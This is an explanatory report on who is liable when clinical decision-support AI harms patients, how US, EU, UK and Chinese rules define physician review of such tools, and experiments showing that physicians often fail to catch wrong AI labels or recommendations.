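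The court allowed her fraud claim against HeartWise to continue because she had evidence that her husband had relied on its advertising. It also revived the negligence claims against the clinic and the doctors on procedural grounds, without deciding whether the doctors were negligent, and sent the case back to the lower court. The ruling treated accurate rules as HeartWise's responsibility, so a patient who can prove that a tool's rules were wrong could have a claim against its developer. Proving an error would be harder with a machine-learning model, which has no written rules for an expert to criticise.

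Outside medicine, courts may be moving towards developer liability. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, says in Bettelheim (2026), *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, that American courts are concluding that companies are responsible for the actions of AI systems they design, train and deploy. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* describes a pending medical case that accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence. ChatGPT gave its medical advice directly to the patient, so the case is unlikely to settle how a developer and a reviewing doctor should share the blame.

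### How mock jurors judge a doctor who overrides the tool

Because there are so few real cases, researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented ones. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer recruited about 2,000 American adults in March 2020 for *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an AI system to recommend chemotherapy doses. The system recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks or a non-standard dose of 4,500 mg. The doctor gave either the recommended dose or the other one, and the patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, with higher ratings implying less liability.

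Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024. They analysed answers from 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts whom the court appoints, whereas American juries choose between experts hired by each side. The average ratings were:

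| Dose the doctor gave | Dose the AI advised | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Non-standard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Non-standard | Non-standard | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In 2020, participants rated a doctor 1.22 points higher when the AI agreed with the dose the doctor gave, whether or not that dose was standard. Giving the standard dose raised the rating by only 0.68 points. Price and colleagues had expected standard care to protect a doctor who rejects unusual advice, but participants gave more weight to whether the doctor had followed the AI. In 2023, the AI's agreement raised American adults' ratings by only 0.42 points, about a third as much. The wording of the question had changed slightly,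 so a change in attitudes may not explain the whole drop.

Doctors thus have the clearest incentive to defer when the AI recommends standard care. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that to overrule such advice, a doctor would need to firmly believe that another option is much better for the patient. When the advice was non-standard, the 2023–24 participants judged accepting and rejecting it about equally reasonable.

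These ratings are not verdicts, and nearly all the averages were above the midpoint of the scale. Both experiments used a single story about one drug. Tobia and colleagues excluded 34% of participants from the first experiment and 43% from the second for failing attention or comprehension checks or not finishing, but they found the same pattern when they included everyone they had excluded.

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues asked 1,334 adults which side they would support in a lawsuit against a radiologist, according to the university's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In one case, the radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered permanent brain damage. In the other, the radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died. When an AI had flagged the abnormality, 72.9% sided with the patient in the first case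 and 78.7% in the second. Both shares were lower when the AI had missed it too. Bernstein interprets this to mean that a radiologist who misses something the AI correctly found could be worse off in court than one who misses it without using AI.

Jurors in such a trial hear about the one time the AI was right and the radiologist was wrong, but not about the false alarms the radiologist correctly dismissed. Giving jurors the AI's error rates made them less likely to side with the patient. According to 2 Minute Medicine, these were the false omission rate, which is the share of scans the AI called clear that contained the abnormality, and the false discovery rate, which is the share of flagged scans that did not contain it. A juror who knows that most of a tool's flags are false alarms can more easily see why a careful doctor might dismiss one.

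People's judgments also depended on how many times the radiologist read the scan. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports a follow-up experiment with 282 participants. Almost 75% thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care after a single reading, but only 53% thought so after two, although the mistake and the injury were the same.

A doctor's legal risk depends on how often patients are harmed as well as on how jurors see the decision. In an invented example, following a tool harms 10% of a group of patients and overriding it harms 6%. Suppose every injured patient sues, and juries find against the doctor in 40% of cases where the doctor followed the tool and 75% where the doctor overrode it. The doctor would then lose lawsuits over 4.0% of patients by following the tool and 4.5% by overriding it, so following it would be legally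 safer even though it harms more patients. A large enough difference in harm would make overriding the legally safer choice.

The incentive to accept the tool's advice is strongest when that means ordering another test, because an unnecessary scan rarely leads to a lawsuit. Bernstein worries about such defensive medicine, which raises costs and makes patients anxious. But prescribing an anticoagulant because of a false alarm can cause a fatal bleed, so doctors then face legal risk whether or not they accept the advice.

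Some clinicians already worry about overriding a tool. In interviews for *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, 3 of 20 British health professionals mentioned the legal consequences of not following a recommendation. Clinicians in *Clinical implementation of suicide risk prediction models in healthcare* feared that patients or families could sue them for acting on a warning too slowly or not at all.

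### Proposals for sharing liability

In November 2026, the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient despite being used as intended. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations. Where a hospital, insurer or vendor requires doctors to use a particular tool, the AMA says that organisation should be responsible for harmful errors. In an October issue brief, it argued that physicians can't be expected to prevent AI from harming patients when they don't control much of its development and use (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*).

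The AMA also wants physicians to make the final decision, so it is asking for authority with less liability. The two positions are compatible if the protection covers only errors a careful doctor could not have caught. "Used as intended" is a vaguer test. Developers generally intend doctors to check the output, but it is unclear whether accepting an obviously wrong category would count as proper use.

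Developer liability makes the most sense for faults built into the tool, such as poor calibration or a weakness the company knew about but did not disclose, because the developer can correct these for every patient at once. But patients can win such cases only if the law treats software as a product and makes defects easier to prove. The European Union adopted a revised product liability directive in 2024 that covers software, and Lawton and colleagues think Britain may need similar reforms. Developers facing large claims might raise prices or stop offering tools for high-risk decisions.

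It makes sense to hold hospitals liable for mistakes in choosing, setting up and monitoring a tool. The Epic sepsis model needed very different cut-offs in different health systems, and no doctor could have worked them out at the bedside. A hospital can compare predictions with outcomes across thousands of patients. English patients can already sue a hospital for its own failures, such as poor staff training, but this is harder than suing the doctor. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor performance, because flaws in opaque systems are difficult to detect from outside. A model's inner workings are indeed hard to examine, but a hospital does not need to understand them to notice that far fewer patients than predicted are having heart attacks.

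Contracts can undo either arrangement. A developer may require the hospital to cover the developer's losses from lawsuits (an indemnification clause), or bar a doctor who has paid damages from recovering part of the money. Such terms shift the cost to people who may have had no part in negotiating them. The AMA's framework targets vendors' indemnification clauses, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026). *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* (Ridley) summarises Price and colleagues' advice to doctors, which includes helping to vet tools before a hospital buys them and checking that malpractice insurance covers their use.

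Insurance can also spread the cost between the parties. Lawton and colleagues discuss a proposal by Helen Smith and Kit Fotheringham for clinicians and software companies to pay into a common scheme that covers harm from AI. Patients would have a solvent source of compensation, and nobody would need to trace each injury to one party. Contributions would be hard to set because insurers have few past claims from which to estimate the risk. If every developer paid the same amount, the makers of safe tools would subsidise the makers of dangerous ones.

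*Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* recommends shared strict liability, under which the responsible parties pay without proof that anyone was careless. No-fault compensation goes further. A public fund pays injured patients no matter who was to blame, as New Zealand's does for injuries from medical treatment. This would spare doctors a finding of fault and patients a long lawsuit. But causation would remain a problem, because the woman who had a heart attack without a statin would still struggle to show that the drug would have prevented it. A fund also gives developers little reason to improve their tools unless it charges them more when their products cause more injuries.

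Lawton and colleagues would also change the tools to give doctors more control over the decisions for which the law holds them responsible. Software that would otherwise recommend insulin could predict blood test results and the risk of a heart attack under each treatment, and the doctor and patient would choose. The researchers think doctors could more fairly accept liability for such a decision. The developer would still be responsible for a wrong prediction.

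### Does personal liability keep doctors attentive?

The main argument against shifting liability is that a doctor who expects somebody else to pay has less reason to check. A developer cannot know that a nurse entered another patient's cholesterol or that the patient had a bleeding ulcer last month. If the doctor has no stake in catching such problems, the review may become a formality.

There is little evidence that fear of a lawsuit makes doctors check a tool more carefully. In one experiment, jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who read the scan twice, so the law could in principle reward careful work. But the experiment did not test whether liability leads radiologists to read scans twice, or whether they catch more errors when they do. Extra tests and anxious responses to warnings are signs that liability affects behaviour, but a doctor can order a scan for legal protection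 without thinking harder about the patient. Lawton and colleagues warn that some clinicians may turn the tool off. Researchers could test the effect better by planting errors in a tool's output and comparing how many of those errors doctors catch under different liability rules.

Reformers can accept that the threat of liability makes doctors more attentive and still reject the present arrangement, because the threat can only improve checks that the doctor is able to make. Under a rule based on control, a doctor would remain liable for giving an anticoagulant to a patient whose chart records a recent bleed, while the developer would be liable for a miscalibrated score. Blame would be harder to assign if the doctor could have found the bleed in the chart but the hospital had allowed only two minutes for the review.

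## What regulators require of the tool and of the doctor

Courts usually examine a doctor's review only after a patient is harmed, but regulators set requirements in advance. Many of these requirements assume that a professional will check the software's output. In the United States, decision-support software can be exempt from device regulation if it lets doctors check the basis of its recommendations. The European Union requires developers of high-risk AI to make human oversight possible, and its data protection law restricts decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Some American states and the Chinese government regulate the doctor's role directly.

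### Four tests for exemption from US device law

The FDA regulates most software for diagnosing or treating disease as a medical device, so a developer may have to show the agency that a product is safe and effective before selling it. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted decision-support software that passes four tests. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency currently interprets those tests, but this guidance does not bind courts or companies.

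1. Data test: the software does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as an electrocardiogram tracing.
2. Information test: it displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as patient records, test results or guidelines.
3. Recommendation test: it supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
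4. Review test: its developer intends the professional to be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, and not to rely primarily on it.

Software has to pass all four tests to be exempt. ArteraAI's prostate cancer test fails the data test because it analyses biopsy slides, and no amount of disclosure by the company changes that. A single blood glucose result counts as information, but a stream of readings from a continuous monitor counts as a pattern. A cardiovascular score that uses age, blood pressure and cholesterol would pass the data and information tests. Chatbots that advise patients fail the recommendation test because the exemption covers only software for professionals.

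An exempt tool can reach doctors without the FDA having checked its accuracy. In effect, the law relies on doctors to catch poor recommendations, which is why the review test matters so much.

### What the doctor must be able to check

For software to pass the review test, the FDA recommends that developers state who should use it and for which patients. They should list the inputs and explain how to obtain them. They should also describe how they built and tested the software, so that a doctor can judge whether the data came from similar patients and whether the tool works less well in some groups. Each output should come with the relevant facts about the patient, including any missing or unexpected values. The FDA wants all this in plain language, even if the algorithm is complex or a trade secret. Developers may use another approach if it achieves the same end.

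The doctor of the woman with a 4.6% cardiovascular risk would be able to see which cholesterol result the software had used, whether her kidney function was missing, and how well the equations had performed in women of her age. The doctor could use this information to catch a result from the wrong patient, but would still have to ask about past pregnancies to learn that she had had preeclampsia.

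Two of the FDA's examples show that whether a program is regulated as a device can depend on what it discloses to the doctor. Both programs compare a patient's diagnosis and demographics with a database of clinical studies and produce a ranked list of treatments. The first, which ranks cancer drugs, gives the doctor the full study reports, identifies the studies that best match the patient, and shows the warnings on each drug's label. The FDA considers it exempt. The second ranks treatments for depression but provides neither the full reports nor the matching studies, so the FDA regulates it as a device, although nothing in the examples suggests that its rankings are less accurate.

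In another example, a developer trained software on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites to suggest follow-up after a mammogram. Despite its large training set, the software fails the review test because the doctor can't see which facts it took from the record, whether the developer tested it on separate data, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

The review test concerns what the developer intends and provides, so a doctor who accepts every cancer ranking without opening a study does not turn the software into a regulated device. The FDA says some developers may need usability testing to show that they have met the test. It is unclear how the test applies to opaque machine-learning models. The law firm Covington notes that the guidance never directly addresses how AI tools could pass, although the FDA's commissioner presented the guidance as a way to promote innovation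 in AI.

### How the FDA relaxed its reading in 2026

The previous guidance, from 2022, was much stricter about risk scores. According to the text reproduced in Innolitics' *FDA Guidance Clinical Decision Support Software*, software failed the recommendation test if it identified "a risk probability or risk score for a specific disease or condition" or gave one recommended treatment instead of a list. By itself, this guidance made even a simple cardiovascular calculator a device, although other FDA policies could still spare it from enforcement.

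Industry lawyers objected that Congress had written no such limits. King & Spalding argued in *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* that the statute's only test is whether software supports or provides recommendations. An industry group, the CDS Coalition, petitioned the FDA in February 2023 to withdraw the guidance, and the agency refused in January 2025, according to the National Law Review. But the FDA loosened the rules in a new text, which it published on 6 January 2026 without first asking for public comment and reissued on 29 January with a minor correction.

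The 2026 guidance no longer states that risk scores fail the recommendation test, but it does not declare them exempt. Instead, the FDA lists some scores for which it does not intend to enforce the device rules, a policy called enforcement discretion. It applies the same policy to software that recommends a single option if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

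Lawyers disagree about how to read the guidance. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* tells clients that software giving a single recommendation can now count as exempt. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, argue that such software still fails the recommendation test and that the FDA has simply chosen not to act, so it could change its mind. The wording of the guidance supports their reading.

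As Covington points out, the FDA does not explain how to tell when only one option is "clinically appropriate". A developer could cite the American guideline to defend a program that recommended a high-intensity statin for a patient with a 12% ten-year risk. The case for recommending a statin for the woman at 4.6% would be weaker, because the guideline advises discussing treatment at that level.

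The FDA also moved its discussion of automation bias from the recommendation test to the review test. In 2022 it reasoned that people are more likely to accept a single answer than to pick uncritically from a list, but the new guidance omits that argument. Under the review test, the agency considers how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is. A bare "high risk" label therefore counts less against a tool than it used to, as long as the doctor has the time and information to question it.

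Cooley complains that the FDA supports its concern with a single aerospace paper from 2004. That citation is weak, but Lyell and colleagues' prescribing experiment and Sivaraman and colleagues' sepsis study provide better evidence for the concern. The sepsis study also gives some support to the argument the FDA dropped, since a single recommendation drew physicians towards the treatment it named.

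The FDA also lets developers disclose less than before. They can summarise their general approach at a level of detail that suits the user, and the agency warns against overloading doctors with information. Gonzalez and Newberger welcome this for companies with complex or proprietary algorithms, but they question whether the FDA has put innovation ahead of safety, since inadequately validated risk scores can harm patients.

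### Which risk categories remain regulated

The agency's examples include several pairs of similar tools that it treats differently. The tools in the middle column must also meet the remaining tests.

| Use | Exempt, or a device the FDA leaves alone | Regulated |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular risk | Predicts future events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts an event in the next 24 hours |
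| Digoxin, a heart drug | Flags low potassium or magnesium when a doctor prescribes it | Estimates the likelihood of digoxin poisoning and recommends an antidote for patients at high risk |
| Antibiotics | Recommends a specific drug from symptoms, hospital stays and past antibiotics | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
| Death after surgery | Estimates risk at 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate action |

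Urgency explains most of these differences. The FDA assumes that a doctor making an urgent decision probably won't have time to review the basis for a recommendation, so it regulates the software instead. One of its examples of a device is software that detects sepsis from patient records and sounds an alarm. The Epic Sepsis Model's alerts fit that description, though the guidance does not name any product.

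The agency has not defined "time-critical". In its examples, software that uses daily heart rate, oxygen and blood pressure readings to predict a hospital stay for heart failure counts as time-critical, while a long-term cardiovascular score does not. A developer whose tool predicts strokes over the next month can't tell from the guidance whether the tool counts as time-critical.

It is less clear whether the FDA regulates predictions of how a patient will respond to treatment. Cooley includes them in its list of regulated software, but the FDA's guidance has no such general category. One of the guidance's examples of exempt software predicts which class of over-the-counter allergy drug is likely to help a patient most. The FDA would regulate a response prediction if the software analysed slides or genetic sequences, if the decision were urgent, or if the doctor could not review the evidence,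 as with the depression rankings. A response prediction based on ordinary records could escape regulation, although it is harder to verify than a risk estimate.

The FDA is considering a different approach for generative AI, software that writes answers to open-ended questions. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper and asked the public for comments (FDA, 2026). Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes a grid that grades software by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. A cardiovascular risk score is among the least directive outputs. Software that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat without a clinician ranks as less risky than software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke without one. Adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction would not make it less directive.

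Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing health providers have urged the FDA to make developers responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency plans to draft guidance on generative AI over the coming year and to finalise separate guidance on AI-enabled devices.

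### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

American law exempts some tools because a doctor can review them, while the EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for tools that are already regulated. An AI system counts as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device rules require an outside body to assess it. According to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, this covers the vast majority of AI medical devices, including clinical decision support. A calculator that only adds up points under rules written by people, as CHADS2 does, probably falls outside the Act's definition of AI, though it may still be a medical device.

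Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Whoever oversees a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. Developers must also help users stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Under Article 26, a hospital that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

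These duties do not apply yet. An amendment known as the AI Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026 according to the National Law Review, postponed them. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices. For stand-alone uses that the Act lists separately, such as recruitment, credit assessment and emergency patient triage, they will apply from 2 December 2027. A hospital's triage software might therefore have to comply by the earlier date.

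Manufacturers lobbied unsuccessfully to meet the AI requirements through the device rules alone, although the European Commission can now limit AI Act duties that repeat existing ones. Taylor Wessing notes that a separate Commission proposal of December 2025 would make the device rules the main framework and apply the AI Act to medical devices only to a limited extent. If legislators adopt it, the oversight duties for medical AI could change again before they take effect.

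### When a score counts as a decision

In Europe, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are narrower for health data. An automated decision may use such data only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and only with suitable safeguards.

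A risk category may fall under Article 22 even if a doctor signs off on the final decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice rejected the argument that a credit score fell outside the article because someone else made the final decision. The case involved SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells banks scores estimating how likely a person is to repay a debt. A woman whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. The agency described its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy, and said its customers made the actual decisions.

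The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges also reasoned that applicants would be less protected if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. An applicant would then have to ask the bank for an explanation, and the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

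Suppose a hospital's software labels patients with a suspected infection as low or high risk, and its doctors withhold antibiotics from nearly everyone labeled low risk. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, the label may itself count as the decision. The hospital would then need a legal basis for automated decisions using health data, and patients could demand that a person reconsider their case and could ask for an explanation. In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the same court held that people are entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula is not enough.

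There are good reasons to doubt that the judgment extends to medicine. It concerned contracts, and a bank clerk usually has little to go on besides a credit score, whereas a doctor can examine the patient. Patients can also refuse a treatment, though this does not help those whose doctor never offers it. Extending the judgment to medicine is therefore plausible where doctors follow a risk label without making their own assessment, but weak where they routinely examine the patient and consider the label alongside their findings.

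It may be difficult to prove which of these is happening, because a careful doctor will also seldom depart from an accurate tool. The court gave no method for measuring how strongly someone draws on a score. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22, but mainly to clarify when automated decisions are allowed.

### American duties on discrimination and review

American hospitals have their own duties, even for tools that the FDA exempts. A 2024 federal rule under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids health providers and insurers that receive federal funds to discriminate through "patient care decision support tools", which include anything that supports clinical decisions, even a paper flowchart. Since May 2025, these organisations have had to make reasonable efforts to find tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability,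 and to reduce any risk of discrimination from using them. In October 2025, a federal court struck down the rule's protections for gender identity but left its other requirements for decision support tools in place.

The rule does not ban such inputs. PREVENT no longer uses race but still uses age and sex, so a hospital would have to identify it and consider whether its use could disadvantage anyone unfairly. The neighbourhood deprivation index in the full version is a harder case, because it measures none of the listed characteristics but may be correlated with race. It seems to fall outside the duty to search for tools but within the general ban on discrimination. Giving these duties to organisations makes sense because a single doctor can hardly detect unfair effects, as with poor calibration.

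Several states also require a professional to review what AI produces. A Texas law in force since September 2025 lets practitioners use AI to recommend a diagnosis or treatment if they tell patients they use it and review all the records it creates in line with the state medical board's standards. Illinois passed a law in August 2025 that forbids therapists from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions and from using its treatment plans without reviewing and approving them. Utah, by contrast, has suspended its licensing rules for software that renews prescriptions.

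California's best-known law on the subject applies to insurers. Since January 2025, only a licensed physician or another qualified professional may deny, delay or reduce care on the ground that it is not medically necessary. Insurers can still use software to approve care. This distinction is reasonable for insurance, where a wrongful denial is the main danger to patients. It would work badly for prescribing, because starting an unnecessary anticoagulant can be as harmful as withholding a necessary one.

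### China's ban on automatic prescriptions

China's national rules on supervising online medical care, issued in 2022, bar AI software from replacing doctors in providing care. The doctor who sees the patient must personally issue the prescription, and the rules strictly forbid using AI to generate prescriptions automatically. A service like Doctronic's would be hard to reconcile with these rules once advance review ends.

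In November 2025, China's National Health Commission and other agencies published a plan to make AI assistance available in nearly all primary care by 2030. Chinese doctors can therefore expect many more recommendations from software, while remaining personally responsible for each prescription. The ban clearly covers a system that sends a prescription to a pharmacy without a doctor, but it is less clear whether it covers software that fills in the drug and dose for a doctor to approve with one click.

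### How much review is enough?

These rules use words such as "review", "oversight" and "approve" without specifying how much work they involve. The FDA asks whether a doctor could review the basis for a recommendation, but does not require anyone to do so. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that a person be able to override the system, but sets no minimum time for considering the output. For certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the Act requires at least two qualified people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, but no equivalent rule applies to doctors who use a risk category.

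European data protection authorities have come closest to defining meaningful human involvement. In their guidance on Article 22, last revised in 2018, they warn organisations that they cannot avoid the rules by adding a token human review. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Britain took up the idea in its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" but does not specify how much involvement is meaningful.

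Suppose one doctor approves 60 risk categories in ten minutes, and another spends three hours on the same 60, opening every chart. Both could tell a Texas inspector that they had reviewed the AI's records, and the software would be exempt from FDA regulation in both cases. Only the European guidance, which does not bind the courts, clearly counts against the first doctor, who cannot have considered all the relevant data in ten seconds per category.

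## Whether physicians notice when the category is wrong

Spending three hours instead of ten minutes reviewing 60 risk categories protects patients better only if the extra time helps the doctor find the wrong ones. AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare quality research, warns that human oversight relies on people reviewing AI output effectively and consistently, which they do not always do. Researchers test whether doctors notice errors by planting some in a tool's output and counting how many the doctors correct.

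Whether physicians notice an error depends heavily on what kind it is. A dose far outside the usual range looks wrong in a single patient. But one patient's outcome won't reveal that a label predicting a poor response to a drug is worthless, because some patients recover without the drug and others fail to recover with it. Physicians can discover that such a label is wrong only by comparing many patients.

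### Sixty patients with meaningless labels

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians notice when an AI's category is wrong. Doctors recruited through an online survey platform imagined treating a rare disease with a drug still under development. Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients, one at a time. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as "lowly sensitive", meaning less likely to improve with it. The doctor decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. At the end, the doctor rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100.

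The labels had no bearing on recovery in either experiment. In the first, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Vinas and colleagues define effectiveness as the difference between these figures, so the correct rating was 50 for both groups. In the second experiment, with different doctors, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they took the drug, so the correct rating was 0.

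| | Labeled highly sensitive | Labeled lowly sensitive | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (105 physicians): share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Experiment 1: average effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51 | 50 |
| Experiment 2 (118 physicians): share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: average effectiveness rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the best policy was to treat everyone. The average doctor treated about ten fewer patients in the "lowly sensitive" group than in the other group, and each of those ten had a 20% chance of recovery instead of 70%. The false label therefore led to about five fewer recoveries per doctor. In the second experiment, doctors gave a useless drug to most of the patients labeled highly sensitive and rated it better than moderately effective for them.

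The rating of 69.5 is not clearly a mistake, because a doctor might take "effectiveness" to mean the share of treated patients who recover, which was 70%. But this can't explain why doctors rated the drug about 19 points higher in one group than in the other, since it worked equally well in both by any definition. In the second experiment, the rating for the highly sensitive group was again close to 70, so some doctors may have reported how many treated patients got better without asking how many would have recovered without the drug.

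### How treating by the label hides the error

In the first experiment, the doctors' own decisions made the label look accurate. The average treatment rates imply roughly these results for each doctor:

| Label | Treated, and recovered | Untreated, and recovered | All recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly sensitive | 19 of 27 | 1 of 3 | 65% |
| Lowly sensitive | 12 of 17 | 3 of 13 | 48% |

A doctor who remembers only how each group fared will recall that patients labeled highly sensitive did better, just as the AI predicted. They did better only because the doctor gave them an effective drug more often than the other group. To find the error, the doctor has to compare only the treated patients in each group, who recover at a rate of about 70% under both labels.

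In the second experiment, overall recovery was the same in both groups, so comparing recoveries by label would have given doctors reason to doubt the AI. But a doctor who counted only the patients who recovered after taking the drug would have seen about 16 in the highly sensitive group and 8 in the other. Doctors had to look at untreated patients to find out that the drug did nothing, and on average they left only six or seven of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated. Vinas and colleagues describe this as a mixture of confirmation bias, since doctors used the drug mainly where they expected it to work, and a causal illusion, in which people credit a treatment with recoveries because treatment and recovery are both common.

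Doctors who gave the drug to more of the "lowly sensitive" patients also rated it as more effective for them. The correlation was 0.40 in the first experiment and 0.57 in the second. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because coming to believe that the drug worked in this group may have led doctors to prescribe it more.

The doctors in the experiment had better feedback than most real prescribers because they learned every patient's outcome immediately. A doctor who withholds hormone therapy from a man with prostate cancer because a test predicts no benefit may wait years to see whether the cancer spreads. If all doctors follow such a label, that group will have no treated patients to compare with the untreated ones.

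### How far the experiments apply to real patients

Other features of the experiments made the task harder than real practice. The doctors saw only a label for each patient, with no medical history, examination or test results, and could only give the drug or withhold it. The disease was invented, so they could not draw on prior knowledge of it to contradict the AI. Vinas and colleagues designed the task this way to isolate the effect of the label, and they advise caution in applying the results to real decisions.

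The researchers also didn't tell participants whether anyone had validated the AI. They think most participants probably assumed that someone had, and would have given more weight to the patients' results if the tool had been described as experimental. Some deference to the AI was reasonable for a doctor who made that assumption. With 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, equal recovery rates cannot rule out a real difference of 20 percentage points, so most doctors would be right to trust a properly validated score over the results of their last 44 patients.

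Vinas and colleagues concede that they cannot fully separate bias from sensible deference. They reply that a doctor who follows the label when prescribing can still report accurately on what happened, so the effectiveness ratings should have been closer to the evidence. This is persuasive for the second experiment, where the doctors had seen that untreated patients recovered as often as treated ones. But even there, the label implied that the drug worked for some patients, so a doctor who trusted it had a reason to expect some effect.

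Doctors who were wary of AI were not measurably less influenced by its labels. In their first experiment, Vinas and colleagues asked participants how reliable the AI had been and what they thought of AI in general. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, neither answer was significantly related to how strongly the label affected treatment. The same team found the same pattern among members of the public in an earlier study. Since they did not test the two groups side by side, it is unclear whether medical training reduces the label's effect.

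### Wrong advice from a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in the summer of 2025. The 44 participants, all physicians in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as the usual reference sources. Half of the physicians received the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

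Assessors who did not know each physician's group scored the diagnoses and reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed set, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Physicians put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases with unaltered recommendations and 76.1% with the flawed set. Only half of the recommendations differed between the groups, so the adjusted gap in scores on the altered cases was presumably closer to 28 points.

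Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that any wrong information would have this effect, whether or not it came from software. The trial can't test this objection because no group received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook. It did find that wrong advice led to worse diagnoses than right advice, even among trained physicians who were free to ignore it. It doesn't show whether flawed advice left physicians worse off than no advice, because no group worked without AI.

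*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on drug doses in intensive care in which an AI's suggestion influenced doctors' prescriptions more than information about what other doctors had prescribed. This isn't necessarily bias, since a tool trained on thousands of patients may deserve more weight than one colleague.

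The objection affects which remedy to choose. If doctors trust software too much, warning them about software might help, but if they are poor at spotting wrong information in general, they need an independent way to check it. But the objection does not support the assumption behind the FDA's exemption that a physician's review will catch a tool's mistakes. A missed mistake harms the patient regardless of why the physician missed it.

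### Earlier experiments

Researchers had documented the problem well before language models. In the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, medical students missed dangerous prescriptions more often when the system failed to raise an alert than when they worked without alerts. Correct alerts reduced missed errors by 38 to 47 percentage points, depending on scenario type, so the students had good reason to pay attention to the system.

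Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, asked 220 American clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for fictitious patients. Five experts had already rated each drug for each patient as a poor (0), fair (0.5) or best (1) choice. Clinicians working alone scored 0.357 on average. Their score fell to 0.299 with a wrong recommendation and did not improve significantly with a right one (0.384). Following every recommendation would have given a score of 0.667. The clinicians had no chance to learn how reliable the tool was, because the researchers presented each recommendation as coming from a different model.

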